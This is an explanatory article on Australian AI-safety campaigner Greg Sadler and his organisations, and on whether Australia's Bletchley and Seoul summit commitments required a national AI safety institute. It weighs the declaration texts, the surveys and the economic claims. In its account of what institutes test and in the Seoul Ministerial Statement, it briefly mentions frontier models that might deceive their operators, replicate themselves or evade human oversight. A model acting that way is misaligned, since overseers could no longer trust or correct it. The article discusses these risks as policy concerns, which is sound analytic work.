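# Greg Sadler on Australia's commitments at the Bletchley and Seoul AI summits

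## Greg Sadler, Good Ancestors and the documents Australia signed

Greg Sadler is an Australian policy advocate and former public servant who campaigns for government action on the risks of artificial intelligence. He is chief executive of Good Ancestors, a charity, and spokesperson for Australians for AI Safety, a coalition of experts and members of the public. In much of his campaigning, he has accused the government of delay. Australia signed statements on AI safety at international summits at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023 and in Seoul in May 2024. Sadler argues that signing them obliged Australia to create a national AI safety institute, which the government announced only on 25 November 2025. Australians for AI Safety's *AI experts cautiously optimistic about Government's AI Safety Institute announcement* (2025) called this step long-awaited.

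### Sadler and his two organisations

Sadler came to AI from emergency and security policy. The author note in Open Forum's *Time for an Australian AI safety institute?* mentions earlier work on disaster planning and on assessing foreign interference risks. Good Ancestors says on a fundraising page that he spent fifteen years in the Australian public service, held senior posts in catastrophic risk reduction, the COVID-19 response, cyber and critical infrastructure security and counter-terrorism, and worked for a period as a senior political adviser. He also sits on the boards or advisory boards of several charities, including Global Shield and Effective Altruism Australia. In November 2024 he served on the organising committee of the first Australian AI Safety Forum. Gradient Institute (2024) reported that a deputy secretary of the federal industry department opened the forum.

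Good Ancestors makes policy recommendations and lobbies for them. Under its earlier name, Good Ancestors Policy (2023), it told a New South Wales parliamentary inquiry that its purpose was to reduce existential risk (broadly, the risk of human extinction or of a collapse without recovery) and to improve humanity's long-term future. In Good Ancestors' *Horizon 2* (2025), a submission on the national cyber security strategy, the charity still mentioned the long-term future when describing itself but no longer mentioned existential risk. About 80% of its effort goes to AI safety. Its staff adapt overseas research to Australian conditions and do some of their own, such as a survey of 64 specialists about five kinds of AI threat. They promote the results through the media, churches, unions and youth groups, which they call the "outside game", and to ministers, advisers and officials, which they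 call the "inside game".

The charity says this works. It reports roughly ten times as many meetings with elected officials as a year before, and says that the government has used its briefs in internal decisions. Those claims come from an appeal for donations, and the charity adds that it cannot publish all of the evidence for them. On the same page, it discloses that the British AI safety institute funded some of the charity's research on novel AI risks. That funding is relevant because Sadler often points to the institute as an example for Australia, but it doesn't affect what Australia signed.

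Australians for AI Safety began in July 2023 as a website and an open letter to Ed Husic, then Minister for Industry and Science, who was consulting on AI regulation. According to *Australians call for AI safety to be taken seriously* (2023), a post announcing the launch, the signatories asked Husic to recognise catastrophic and existential risks, address them alongside better-known ones, work with other countries on governance, and support safety research. Good Ancestors Policy's *Safe and Responsible AI* presents the coalition as a separate group to which the charity volunteered its help, with Sadler as a spokesperson. The two were more closely tied by the 2025 federal election, and Australians for AI Safety's *Study reveals record-low public trust in Artificial Intelligence* describes the coalition as an initiative that Good Ancestors coordinates. When both bodies make the same point about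 Australia's obligations, they are therefore not independent sources. Most of the people who sign the letters, however, are academics and practitioners with posts elsewhere, and more than 40 of them joined a submission to a Senate inquiry in 2024.

The first letter came out before either summit. In the accompanying release, Australians for AI Safety's *Australian AI leaders join global call for safe AI*, Sadler complained that Husic had dismissed talk of catastrophic harm as "darkly negative". The coalition also pointed to Singapore's new foundation for AI testing tools and noted that Australia had proposed no similar national laboratory. Good Ancestors' own submission that year asked for an Australian lab to assess AI models and build safe ones. Sadler's side therefore wanted something like a national testing body before any government had signed anything. After the summits, he could also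 argue for it on the grounds that Australia had made a commitment.

### What an AI safety institute does

An AI safety institute is a publicly backed body that tests advanced AI models, studies their risks and advises government. Britain founded the first in November 2023. According to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), its mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI, and it would do this through three kinds of work.

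Testing comes first. Specialists call these tests evaluations, and the British plan named four subjects for them:

- whether a model could help someone commit cybercrime, spread disinformation on a large scale or acquire weapons, including through its knowledge of biology and chemistry;
- what a model does to the people who use it and to society, including bias, manipulation and psychological harm, which testers can study partly from usage data after release;
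- how well a model's safeguards hold up, which testers find out by attacking the whole system or by examining one safeguard closely;
- whether a model can deceive its operators, copy itself without help or adapt to human attempts to intervene, any of which might lead to loss of control.

The institute was also meant to do basic research, including on how to evaluate AI systems, since testers may underestimate what a system can do. Its remaining task was to pass information between companies, governments and researchers through voluntary channels.

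The British government gave two reasons why the state should do this. Most testing of the leading models took place inside the companies that built them, and nobody outside could verify the results. Tests that touch on national security also need secret knowledge that only governments hold.

None of this makes the institute a regulator. A regulator applies binding rules and can usually punish those who break them, and the British institute received no such powers. Its founders wrote that it would not decide government regulation, certify any system as "safe" or be responsible for the decision to release one. It can warn a company or a minister, but they may ignore the warning. An Australian government could create an institute without placing any new duties on developers. Sadler's coalition has asked for both an institute and, separately, an Australian AI Act, a proposed law that would place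 mandatory requirements on high-risk AI.

Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Sadler thought the institute's priorities stayed much the same, and suggested that "security" would suit an Australian institute too.

### Bletchley, November 2023

The British government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. On the opening day the UK government (2023) announced that 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union had agreed the Bletchley Declaration. The declaration covered frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the time, and the need for governments to work together on its risks. The signatories affirmed in the opening lines of the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) that AI should be safe, human-centric, trustworthy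 and responsible.

Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles and Husic represented Australia. In his Department of Industry, Science and Resources press release, *Australia signs the Bletchley Declaration at AI Safety Summit*, Husic said safety and ethics had to be built in and "not a bolt-on feature down the track." According to the release, Australia would share expertise with the new British institute, and Bronwyn Fox, chief scientist of the national science agency CSIRO, would join the panel overseeing an annual report on the state of AI science.

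A smaller group met on the second day to discuss testing new models. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists the participants as Australia, nine other countries, the European Union, and companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. China did not attend. The same ten countries and the European Union signed the Seoul Declaration six months later, so Australia was part of the core group from the start.

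Husic explained his view of the risks in a radio interview, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Interview with Sabra Lane, ABC AM*. When Lane said the declaration contained no policy goals, he replied that governments seldom meet to think about regulating a technology at all, and that the summit confirmed the end of self-regulation. He said governments broadly agreed that far more safety testing and auditing was needed. But he doubted that the real worry was "that the robots will take over", and was more concerned that AI-generated misinformation would take over.

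That put Husic some distance from Sadler, whose coalition had spent the winter asking him to take loss of control seriously. The interview is also a fair guide to the government's position on safety institutes. Lane asked why Australia was taking so long to act. Husic mentioned the safety institutes that Britain and the United States were setting up, and presented a responsible AI network as Australia's counterpart. CSIRO had already established the network to bring industry, academia and government together. It might improve practice, but it was not a laboratory for testing frontier models, and Husic did not describe it as one.

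### Seoul, May 2024

South Korea and Britain co-chaired the second summit, in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024. It produced three documents, all of which Australia agreed to. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces them in full.

The leaders of ten countries and the European Union agreed the Seoul Declaration on 21 May. Besides Australia the countries were Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. It is a short text of nine paragraphs on safety, innovation and inclusivity, which the leaders treated as linked goals, and safety institutes come up in only one of the nine. Sadler's case leans mainly on that paragraph. (His coalition's *AI Experts Call for National Safety Institute* (2024), an early statement of the claim, dates the declaration to 24 May,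 which is the day the Australian department published it.)

The Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science is annexed to the declaration and has the same signatories. It covers the technical work of sharing information about models and their limits, monitoring harms and incidents, building tests together, and making each country's methods compatible with the others'. At the end, the leaders stated an ambition to develop an international network.

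On 22 May, ministers from 27 countries, again including Australia, and a representative of the European Union agreed the Seoul Ministerial Statement. China, which had signed at Bletchley, is not listed. The statement is the longest of the three and the most specific about danger. The ministers recognised that a frontier model might give meaningful help to non-state actors seeking chemical or biological weapons. They also recognised that severe risks could arise if a model were able or inclined to evade human oversight, whether by deception or by replicating itself without permission. That possibility is quite close to the robots Husic had played down half a year earlier.

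All four documents, the one from Bletchley and the three from Seoul, are political statements, not treaties. They set out no ratification procedure or penalties and create no body to judge compliance. A government that neglects them breaks no law, but it risks losing credibility with the other signatories. Sadler bases his argument on that credibility. In *Australians for AI Safety launches new election campaign*, a post from March 2025, he calls it "a dangerous precedent" for Australia to commit formally to specific actions and then not follow through.

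### From the Statement of Intent to an international network

Soon after Seoul, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2024) said that Australia would join the network and that the department would coordinate the work across the country's AI experts. Members launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) in San Francisco on 21 November 2024, six months after the summit, with a mission statement that expressly builds on the Statement of Intent. The founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. Kenya joined although it had agreed only to the Ministerial Statement, while Germany and Italy, which had signed the Seoul Declaration, did not join under their own names.

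The network's founding members described themselves as "AI safety institutes and government mandated offices". The second category allowed Australia to join as a founding member a year before it announced its own institute. In its 2025 cyber security submission, Good Ancestors acknowledged that Australia had collaborated on some of the network's research, but argued that without an institute at home, the country lacked the technical capacity to understand the risks or deal with them.

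Members agreed to work on research, testing, shared guidance on how to interpret test results, and the inclusion of countries at every level of development. Joint testing is the most concrete part of this work. The Australian AI Safety Institute's *About us* lists exercises that Australia has contributed to. These covered how models perform in different languages and risks from AI agents (systems that act on their own to pursue a goal), such as data leaks and fraud.

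In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the group became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* says the new name reflects the members' evolving priorities, as they wanted the science of measuring AI to keep pace with the technology. It does not mention the removal of the word "safety", which the trade publication MLex highlighted in its headline, *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025). The British institute had dropped the same word from its own name ten months earlier.

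The group kept the same ten members when its name changed. They met in Seoul in 2026, and the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that they had completed their first joint guidance, which advises independent testers on how to choose benchmarks, draw out a model's full abilities and make results comparable.

Sadler set out his position most fully in *As tensions grow, an Australian AI safety institute is a no-brainer*, published in The Strategist in April 2025. He wrote that Australia had committed under the Seoul Declaration to create an AI safety institute, and was the only signatory yet to meet its commitments. He argued that this was a bad time to break its word to partners such as Britain, South Korea and the European Union, and that an institute would give Australia a say and make it less dependent on others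 for technical knowledge of AI safety.

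## Did Australia promise to create an AI safety institute?

None of the four texts that Australia agreed to at Bletchley and Seoul contains a promise by any government to create an AI safety institute. The closest passage expresses support for institutes and similar bodies that signatories were already building. Sadler's reading still has some support, because the British co-hosts at Seoul wanted a network of such institutes, and two Australian ministers later said publicly that Australia had committed there to having an institute. Sadler also claimed, incorrectly, that Australia was the only signatory without one.

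### How the claim developed

Australians for AI Safety was making the claim by August 2024, when Sadler gave evidence to a Senate inquiry on AI. In a release about the hearing, the coalition wrote that the participants in the Seoul Declaration, including Australia, had committed to "create or expand AI safety institutes", and that Husic had not said how Australia would approach the issue. The charity Good Ancestors used the same argument in a bid for federal money in January 2025. Its *Pre-Budget Submission 2025-26* (2025) states that the "Seoul Declaration commits us to create or expand AI safety institutes", and also argues that the Bletchley Declaration required technical capability to evaluate and reduce AI risks.

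By March 2025, the coalition Australians for AI Safety was also comparing Australia with other countries. Its release for an open letter, *AI Leaders Call for Safety Commitments Ahead of the Federal Election* (2025), called Australia the only signatory yet to establish an institute. Sadler repeated the point in The Strategist two weeks later. In May, when Senator Tim Ayres replaced Husic as industry minister, the coalition's *New Industry Ministers Receive Call to Action from AI Experts* (2025) said that Husic had promised at the Seoul summit that Australia would create an institute, and that every other signatory had kept that commitment.

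The evidence that Husic himself promised an institute is poor. The coalition did not quote him. When the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2024) reported on the summit, it named deeper international cooperation as a key outcome and announced no institute. The coalition's own earlier releases also cast doubt on a promise. In August 2024 it complained that Husic had not explained his approach. In March 2025 it wrote that Senator David Pocock had recommended an institute but that neither major party had taken a position, which would have been wrong if the responsible minister had already made a public promise. Most likely the coalition had treated the government's signature as a personal pledge by Husic.

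By August 2025 the charity Good Ancestors was making a weaker claim, writing in its cyber security submission that Australia had "acknowledged the importance and unique role" of safety institutes by signing the Seoul Declaration. This is closer to what governments agreed, although the phrase about a unique role comes from the separate Ministerial Statement.

### What governments agreed to

The coalition's quotation is six words from the middle of a sentence in paragraph 4 of the Seoul Declaration. In the full text, which the Department of Industry, Science and Resources republished, the leaders say they "support existing and ongoing efforts" by the participants. The coalition replaced "support" with "committed to", but a government can support other countries' efforts without starting one of its own. The coalition also cut off the list, which continues with "research programmes and/or other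 relevant institutions", including supervisory bodies. Even if the leaders had committed to creating something, a research programme would have been enough.

The same sentence does contain a mild undertaking. The leaders "strive to promote cooperation on safety research" and to share best practices by building networks between these organisations. They set no date for either.

In paragraph 2 of the Statement of Intent, the leaders "commend" the work of creating or expanding public or government-backed institutions, including safety institutes. They also say they intend to take steps towards a common scientific understanding of AI safety, which "may include" strengthening one another's capacity for research and testing. Neither this paragraph nor the one on the international network requires a country to have an institute to take part.

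The Ministerial Statement supports Sadler's claim better than any other Seoul text. In paragraph 1.6, the ministers plan to share evaluation datasets and develop guidelines for safety testing through "our AI safety institutes or other relevant institutions". The wording implies that every country has some body able to do this work, and a government without one could not carry out the plan. But "other relevant institutions" could include a department or a national science agency.

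In paragraph 1.2, the ministers recognised their role in establishing frameworks for managing the risks of frontier AI in their own jurisdictions. This supports the coalition's case for an Australian AI Act more than its case for an institute, because an institute would not be a regulator. The ministers also recognised a growing role in promoting outside evaluations, but only of models developed in their own countries, so this role falls mainly to the countries where the large developers work.

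Paragraph W3 contains the statement's most specific plan. Ministers said they would work with companies, civil society and academics to identify the thresholds at which a frontier model's risks would be severe without safeguards. They hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, held in France in February 2025. The coalition's releases of March and May 2025 do not mention this plan, although, unlike the institute, it had a date. However, it was a joint task that Australia could not have completed or failed at alone.

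At Bletchley, the signatories put "developing relevant public sector capability and scientific research" on their agenda for frontier AI, while recognising that their approaches might differ with national circumstances. The chair's statement from the testing session, published by the UK government, was more direct, saying that governments planned, "depending on their circumstances", to invest in public capability for testing and other safety research. Australia took part in that session, and the leaders acknowledged the chair's statement at the start of the Statement of Intent six months later. No other passage comes as close to promising public money for testing. Bletchley therefore supported the charity's budget argument better than Seoul did, though "require" is too strong a word for a plan that depended on each government's circumstances.

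### The case for Sadler's reading

Summit declarations rarely contain binding language. If only binding language counts as a promise, nobody promised anything at Seoul, but governments clearly wanted the public to think they had. It is therefore fair to ask what the signatories were trying to achieve.

On the day of the agreement, the UK government announced in *Global leaders agree to launch first international network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) that nations had committed to work together to launch a network of publicly backed institutions similar to Britain's own. It did not announce that every signatory would found an institute, though such a network makes most sense if its members have them. Several signatories already did. The Atlantic Council noted that Britain, the United States, Japan and Singapore had all established institutes since November 2023, and that the European Union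 had set up an AI Office with a safety unit.

Germany's later decision offers some support too. Pralle, Frei and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* that Germany was implementing its Seoul commitment when it decided to create an institute. They described the commitment as being to support the development of such institutes and nurture networks between them. On their account, a government can fulfil the commitment by founding an institute, but the commitment itself is to "support" their development.

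Sadler's best evidence comes from the Australian government. In *Doorstop on funding an AI Safety Institute*, the press conference announcing the institute, Ayres (2025) called it a commitment that Australia had signed up to in Seoul in May 2024. Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for technology, said the government had "committed to establish an AI Safety Institute at the Seoul AI Summit" and was now delivering on that commitment. The coalition had been saying almost exactly this for fifteen months.

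The government has been more cautious in writing. Ayres and Charlton's joint release that day, *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute* (2025), did not mention Seoul. The day before, officials had advised ministers that the announcement would reaffirm a commitment "to collaborate with international partners on AI safety" (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Establishing the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*, 2026, released under freedom of information law). On its website, the institute describes the Seoul Declaration as confirming a commitment among countries to advance the science of AI safety. In its reply to the Senate inquiry at which Sadler had appeared, the Australian Government (2026) justified the institute mainly by the need to help Australian law keep pace with AI.

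Outside observers also disagreed about what Australia had pledged. The news site The Point (2025) repeated a report by the technology publication InnovationAus that the institute fulfilled a pledge from the previous year. *Australia to establish AI Safety Institute* (2025), by the law firm HSF Kramer, says the Seoul signatories had committed to strengthen international cooperation on AI governance. The UTS Human Technology Institute (2025), a university research centre in Sydney, thought the 2024 commitment was to join the international network.

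The cautious reading fits the texts better. Australia agreed to cooperate on AI safety science and to help build a network, and it accepted in general terms that governments should develop the capability to test AI, but it kept the choice of institution for itself. Ayres and Charlton spoke of a firmer promise only when they were about to fulfil it, and neither had been the responsible minister in May 2024. Their statements don't change what Australia signed, but they make it hard for the government to complain that Sadler exaggerated, because its ministers took credit for keeping the promise he had accused it of breaking.

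### Was Australia the only signatory without an institute?

Among the other signatories of the Seoul Declaration, Britain, the United States, Japan and Singapore had institutes by the time of the summit, and the European Union had its AI Office. Australians for AI Safety noted in August 2024 that Canada and South Korea had moved to create theirs. In January 2025, France announced a national institute, INESIA, which is a partnership of existing state bodies and has no legal entity of its own. This leaves Germany and Italy as the only other signatories without an institute or similar body.

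Germany had no institute in April 2025. Its National Security Council decided to establish one on 8 June 2026, more than two years after the Seoul summit, as Pralle and colleagues pointed out. The Decoder's *Germany's National Security Council greenights an AI Safety Institute* also reported the decision. Germany began with a "virtual" institute drawing on staff at its cyber security office and its network regulator. Australia had announced its own institute more than six months before Germany's decision. Sadler's statement was therefore false when he published it, as were the coalition's versions in March and May and the charity's in August.

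Italy's position is less certain. It had no seat of its own in the international network, which suggests but does not prove that it had no institute. The German case is enough to disprove the claim.

Sadler could reply that Germany and Italy belonged to the network through the European Commission, whose AI Office did safety work on behalf of all member states. Paragraph 4 allows for "other relevant institutions", and the AI Office might count as one. But on that broad reading, Australia also had a reasonable claim to have met the standard already, because it had a government office in the network and its national science agency took part in the network's tests. If only a dedicated national institute counts, both Australia and Germany had failed.

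The phrase "every Seoul-signatory" in the May release has another problem. Kenya had agreed to the Ministerial Statement, but Good Ancestors itself wrote in August 2025 that Kenya had no institute. In the same passage, the charity made the narrower claim that Australia and Kenya were the only members of the international network without one. Germany and Italy do not affect this claim because they were not members in their own right. The narrower claim would have embarrassed the government nearly as much as the one Sadler used.

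These errors weaken Sadler's argument about a dangerous precedent, which he thought more pressing because international norms were already eroding. The argument holds only if Australia had agreed to take a specific action and its partners believed it had let them down. The Seoul texts do not require an institute. Sadler named several partners in The Strategist but cited no complaint from any of them, and they kept working with Australia in the network.

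A weaker form of the argument still holds. If a government takes credit for signing a declaration and later defends its inaction by pointing to the word "support", other governments learn that signing such declarations commits them to nothing. That is a reason for Australia to do more than the minimum, and it applies equally to Germany, which took longer.

### What Australia did without an institute

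Australia did a fair amount of the cooperation that the Seoul texts describe. It was a founding member of the network. In July 2025, it joined seven other countries and the European Commission at a network meeting in Vancouver, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2025). Australia and Canada led the writing of a research agenda on the risks of AI-generated content, which the network published for the meeting.

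The network also released the results of its third joint testing exercise. Its members wanted to improve methods for evaluating AI agents and work towards common practices for testing them. Singapore led the strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the other, on cyber security. Australia contributed to both. The technical work came from Data61 (CSIRO's digital research arm), Gradient Institute, Mileva Security Labs and the AI institute at the University of New South Wales.

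All this fits paragraph 1.6 of the Ministerial Statement quite well, because the department coordinated and "other relevant institutions" supplied the expertise. It is harder to reconcile with Good Ancestors' complaint a month later, in its submission on the national cyber security strategy, that Australia had "taken few tangible steps" on AI risks since Bletchley. The charity acknowledged some collaboration, but the British-led strand of the July exercise covered the same subject as the submission, and Mileva, one of the Australian contributors, had advised the charity on part of its text.

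The complaint was much stronger on capability inside government. The charity argued that Australia depended on evaluations by foreign institutes and by the AI companies themselves. The outside organisations that joined the network's tests could help with an exercise, but they did not give ministers a standing team to examine new models. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources effectively confirmed the gap in its brief of November 2025. Officials reported that parts of the new institute's monitoring and international work were already in place, but in-house testing of frontier AI was not. They expected that testing to be operational by 30 April 2026, almost two and a half years after the governments at Bletchley had put public sector capability on their agenda.

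## Why Sadler wants Australia in international AI safety work

Some of Sadler's reasons for wanting an Australian AI safety institute do not depend on what Australia signed in Seoul. He thinks an institute would give the country some influence over how governments handle frontier AI, reduce its reliance on foreign expertise, and help Australians trust AI enough to use it. The first two are fairly persuasive judgements about international politics. Good Ancestors cites large figures for the third, but they are weaker evidence than it suggests.

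### Influence and dependence

The United States Studies Centre's *Sovereignty through managed dependence* reports that the United States and China released 73 cutting-edge AI models in 2024, and the rest of the world released 13. Australia cannot make those models safe itself, so it has to influence the governments and companies that can. Toby Ord, an Australian philosopher at Oxford, warned in Australians for AI Safety's March 2025 release that the country might have "little say on the AI systems that will increasingly affect its future". An AI safety institute would give Australia technical staff who could help write the tests and standards that other countries adopt. Good Ancestors told the Department of Home Affairs that this would build Australia's credibility in setting global norms.

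But Australia was already involved in some of this work. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *International AI safety report 2025* (2025) lists Bronwyn Fox on the expert panel for that report and several Australian organisations among the contributors. An institute would therefore have more effect on how much Australia could contribute than on whether it was invited. The Lowy Institute, a foreign policy think tank, suggested in 2024 that an institute might help the country collaborate globally. One expert quoted by Cyber Daily went further and argued that Australia, as a trusted middle power, could convene talks in the Indo-Pacific that neither superpower could. Singapore has at least as good a claim to that role, since it had an institute earlier and led part of the international network's testing of AI agents.

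Sadler's more distinctive argument is about dependence. He wrote in The Strategist that dependency had become a bargaining chip in transactional negotiations in other areas of security, and that Australia still had time to avoid this with AI. If only foreign institutes and the developers know what a model can do, Australia has to ask them, and they can refuse or ask for something in return. Sadler gave no example involving AI, but the University of Sydney (2025) reported that the Chinese government wanted to include AI in trade deals, so AI could plausibly become a bargaining chip too.

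An institute would not end this dependence, because its testers would still need access to the models. Developers run closed models on their own computers and decide how much outsiders can examine. In Australians for AI Safety's November 2025 release, Michael Noetel, a University of Queensland researcher who supports the campaign, said the institute would need a leader with credibility in Silicon Valley and staff who could negotiate with companies for access and transparency. A small Australian body would have little to offer in return, and would probably get further by working with allied institutes. It could test open-weight models without permission, because anyone can download them.

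Others worry more about Australia's supply of AI than about its knowledge of the risks. The United States Studies Centre wants Australia to secure continuing access to American frontier models. *AI in Australia's interests* (Kim and Brown, 2026) argues that relying on overseas providers leaves Australia exposed, and that it needs its own AI infrastructure and technology. Sadler's proposal is cheaper than building a national AI industry and compatible with buying American models. He wants ministers to have advisers who can check what a foreign company or institute tells them.

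Sadler thought events abroad had made Australia's involvement more urgent. In April 2025 he described the United States as deregulating its technology sector, taking risks with AI in government and racing China to artificial general intelligence, a theoretical system that would rival human thinking. He concluded that American developers were less likely to deal with dangers at the source, including cyber attacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. China had created its own safety institute and signalled that it wanted to work with the Western network.

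Later reports partly support Sadler's account of American policy. IAPP's *Australia unveils AI policy roadmap* reports that the Trump administration was looking for ways to stop states from regulating AI, a departure from the previous administration's emphasis on safety. But ADM+S, an Australian research centre on automated decision-making, notes that the US government quietly kept strong safeguards for its own use of AI, which casts some doubt on Sadler's remark about risky bets in government.

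The change in politics also affected the institutes. Britain had dropped "safety" from its institute's name, and in June 2025 the US Commerce Department renamed its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Australia might have been joining the project just as its founders lost interest. Even if Sadler is right that little had changed at the British institute, the United States may still have been losing interest. If the US government does less on safety, other governments have more reason to act, but they also lose help from the government closest to most of the leading developers.

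### Avoiding a trade dispute

Sadler also presented an institute as politically safer than an Australian AI Act. His evidence was a March 2025 submission by the Computer & Communications Industry Association, an American lobby group whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and X. By his account, the association urged President Trump to bring Australia's News Media Bargaining Code into a trade war. The code presses large platforms to pay news publishers. In the same submission, the association complained about Australia's proposed rules for high-risk AI models. Sadler inferred that an AI Act might have "a rocky political path", while an institute would let Australia work with its allies without that risk.

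The submission shows that large technology companies wanted Washington to treat Australian rules as a trade problem, but not that Washington would have retaliated against an AI Act. A cautious minister might still not want to risk it. An institute that places no duties on American companies gives them much less to complain about.

For the same reason, the institute cannot make a company hand over a model for testing or fix a fault. Sadler wanted both the institute and the Act, but his trade argument gives a nervous government a reason to choose the institute and drop the Act. Some of his allies did not think an institute was enough. After the government had announced one, Noetel (2026) wrote that Australia should also have mandatory safety testing for frontier systems, independent audits, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers.

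### The economic case

The charity Good Ancestors made its economic argument for an institute in its January 2025 budget submission. It argued that Australians adopt AI slowly because they distrust it, and that an institute would increase their confidence, speed up adoption and make the country richer. It proposed spending A$8–50 million a year and estimated the benefits at A$45–600 billion a year by 2030. By its calculation, the cost would be between 0.001% and 0.1% of the benefits. The lower percentage is the lowest spending divided by the largest benefit, and the higher percentage is the highest spending divided by the smallest benefit.

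The A$45 billion matches the lowest of three estimates in *Australia's Generative AI opportunity* (2023), by Microsoft and the Tech Council of Australia. The report breaks occupations down into tasks and calculates that generative AI could automate 22% of the hours Australians work and assist with another 22%. It estimates the annual value by 2030 at A$45 billion if adoption is slow, A$75 billion if it is medium and A$115 billion if it is fast. Most of the value comes from higher labour productivity.

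Good Ancestors has expressed the gap between slow and fast adoption in three ways:

- fast adoption is worth 2.6 times as much as slow adoption (115 ÷ 45);
- fast adoption is worth 156% more than slow adoption (70 ÷ 45);
- slow adoption is worth 61% less than fast adoption (70 ÷ 115).

These are one finding, although they appear in separate documents.

The A$600 billion appears to come from McKinsey's *Australia's automation opportunity*, a 2019 report that also covered machine learning and advanced robotics. If so, the charity's range runs from slow adoption of generative AI to fast adoption of a much wider set of technologies. More recent forecasts are far below A$600 billion. EY's *The economic upside of Artificial Intelligence for Australia* puts the gain to GDP at A$95–116 billion over the next decade. *Making AI safe, responsible and productive for Australia*, an article in The Policymaker,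 cites a Productivity Commission projection of A$116 billion and calls even that speculative. Farida Akhtar, a finance lecturer at Macquarie University, told Scimex (2025) that AI was expected to bring targeted efficiency gains, not a step change across the economy.

A bigger problem is that the charity compared the cost of an institute with the value of AI as a whole. Australia would get the A$45 billion even if adoption was slow, so perhaps without an institute. It would be fairer to compare the cost with the A$70 billion a year difference between slow and fast adoption. An institute costing A$50 million would pay for itself by closing about 0.07% of that gap. That is a small share, so the charity may well be right that the money would be well spent, but it did not estimate how much an institute would speed up adoption.

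Microsoft and the Tech Council listed "developing trust" as one of twelve challenges, along with the cost of investment, workers' digital skills and intellectual property, so they did not attribute the whole gap to trust. Good Ancestors' 2025 *Australian AI Policy White Paper* nonetheless labelled the gap a "2.6x opportunity from higher trust". The University of Sydney article found that OpenAI also used the A$115 billion figure in its economic blueprint for Australia, and urged caution because the company has a commercial interest in how Australia regulates AI.

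Good Ancestors also hoped Australia could export AI assurance technology, the tools and services used to check that AI systems are safe and work as intended. It pointed to the country's experience in mining safety, aviation standards and food biosecurity, and put the global market at US$276 billion by 2030. Its summary of the submission gives no source for that figure. Forrester's *AI Governance Software Spend Will See 30% CAGR From 2024 To 2030* forecasts US$15.8 billion for off-the-shelf governance software, about a seventeenth as much. Pinsent Masons' *UK government outlines actions to facilitate AI assurance market growth* gives a British projection of £6.5 billion for the domestic assurance market by 2035. Both figures cover only part of the global industry, so they do not disprove the larger forecast, but it must rely on a very broad definition or extremely fast growth. The size of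 the market is also weak evidence of how much of it Australia would win.

The export argument continued after the submission. In 2026, *Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference*, published in Pearls and Irritations, argued that Australia could become a world leader in the field by spending no more than A$100 million a year on the institute.

### Public opinion

The survey the campaign used most came from researchers at the University of Queensland. For *80% of Australians think AI risk is a global priority*, Noetel, Saeri and Graham (2024) surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,141 people in January and February 2024. Respondents' top priority for government action on AI was preventing "dangerous and catastrophic outcomes". About 86% wanted a new government body for AI similar to the Therapeutic Goods Administration, which regulates medicines. Because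 that body would be a regulator, the result supports an AI Act more than an institute. The Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund paid for the survey, and Noetel and Saeri later endorsed the institute in the coalition's press release. Neither fact makes the sample unreliable, but the researchers were allies of the campaign.

The campaign gave two different figures for how many Australians want their country to lead on AI governance. The coalition said 8 in 10 in its March 2025 release, citing a 2024 survey, while the charity said 94% in its white paper. The Queensland researchers contributed to the confusion by reporting 8 in 10 in one summary of their survey and "nine in ten" in another. But the 94% has no footnote in the white paper, although the three percentages beside it do. It may come from a differently worded question, since the charity contrasted leading with waiting for other countries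 to act, and people may reject waiting without having strong views on leadership. Until the charity gives a source, the figure to use is 8 or 9 in 10.

The University of Melbourne and KPMG questioned more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for a second survey, on trust in AI, published in 2025. Good Ancestors cited its findings that half of Australians used AI regularly, 36% were willing to trust it and 78% were concerned about negative outcomes. In its May 2025 release, Australians for AI Safety wrongly described the 78% as people demanding stronger regulation. The error hardly matters, because Melbourne Business School reports that 77% thought regulation was necessary and 76% expected international laws.

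The study supports the economic argument less than the campaign implied. If half of Australians use AI regularly and only 36% are willing to trust it, many must use it without trusting it. Better safeguards could still lead them to use it more, or for more important work. In the Melbourne study, 83% said they would be more willing to trust AI with assurances such as compliance with international standards. In another survey, reported by CFOtech Australia, 40% of respondents had already adopted AI but would feel more comfortable with better governance.

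The coalition also claimed that Australians were the most worried about AI in the world. Good Ancestors' budget submission put the share of Australians who were worried at 69%, and the coalition's March release cited a 2023 Ipsos survey that found Australians the most "nervous" about AI. In The Strategist, Sadler rightly limited the claim to countries with data. "Nervous" is also vague, and could describe worry about scams and job losses as easily as worry about loss of control.

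Only one of these results was about an institute. In a University of Queensland survey from November 2025, 90% of respondents said they would trust AI more if Australia had an institute working to understand its risks. However, people seldom tell a pollster that a safeguard would make no difference to them. The Minderoo Foundation (2026) found in February that only 9% of Australians had heard of Australia's institute or the government's National AI Plan. Once given some basic information, most thought these could be effective. To raise public trust, an institute therefore has to become known, which is a different task from testing models well.

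### Summits, neighbours and a treaty

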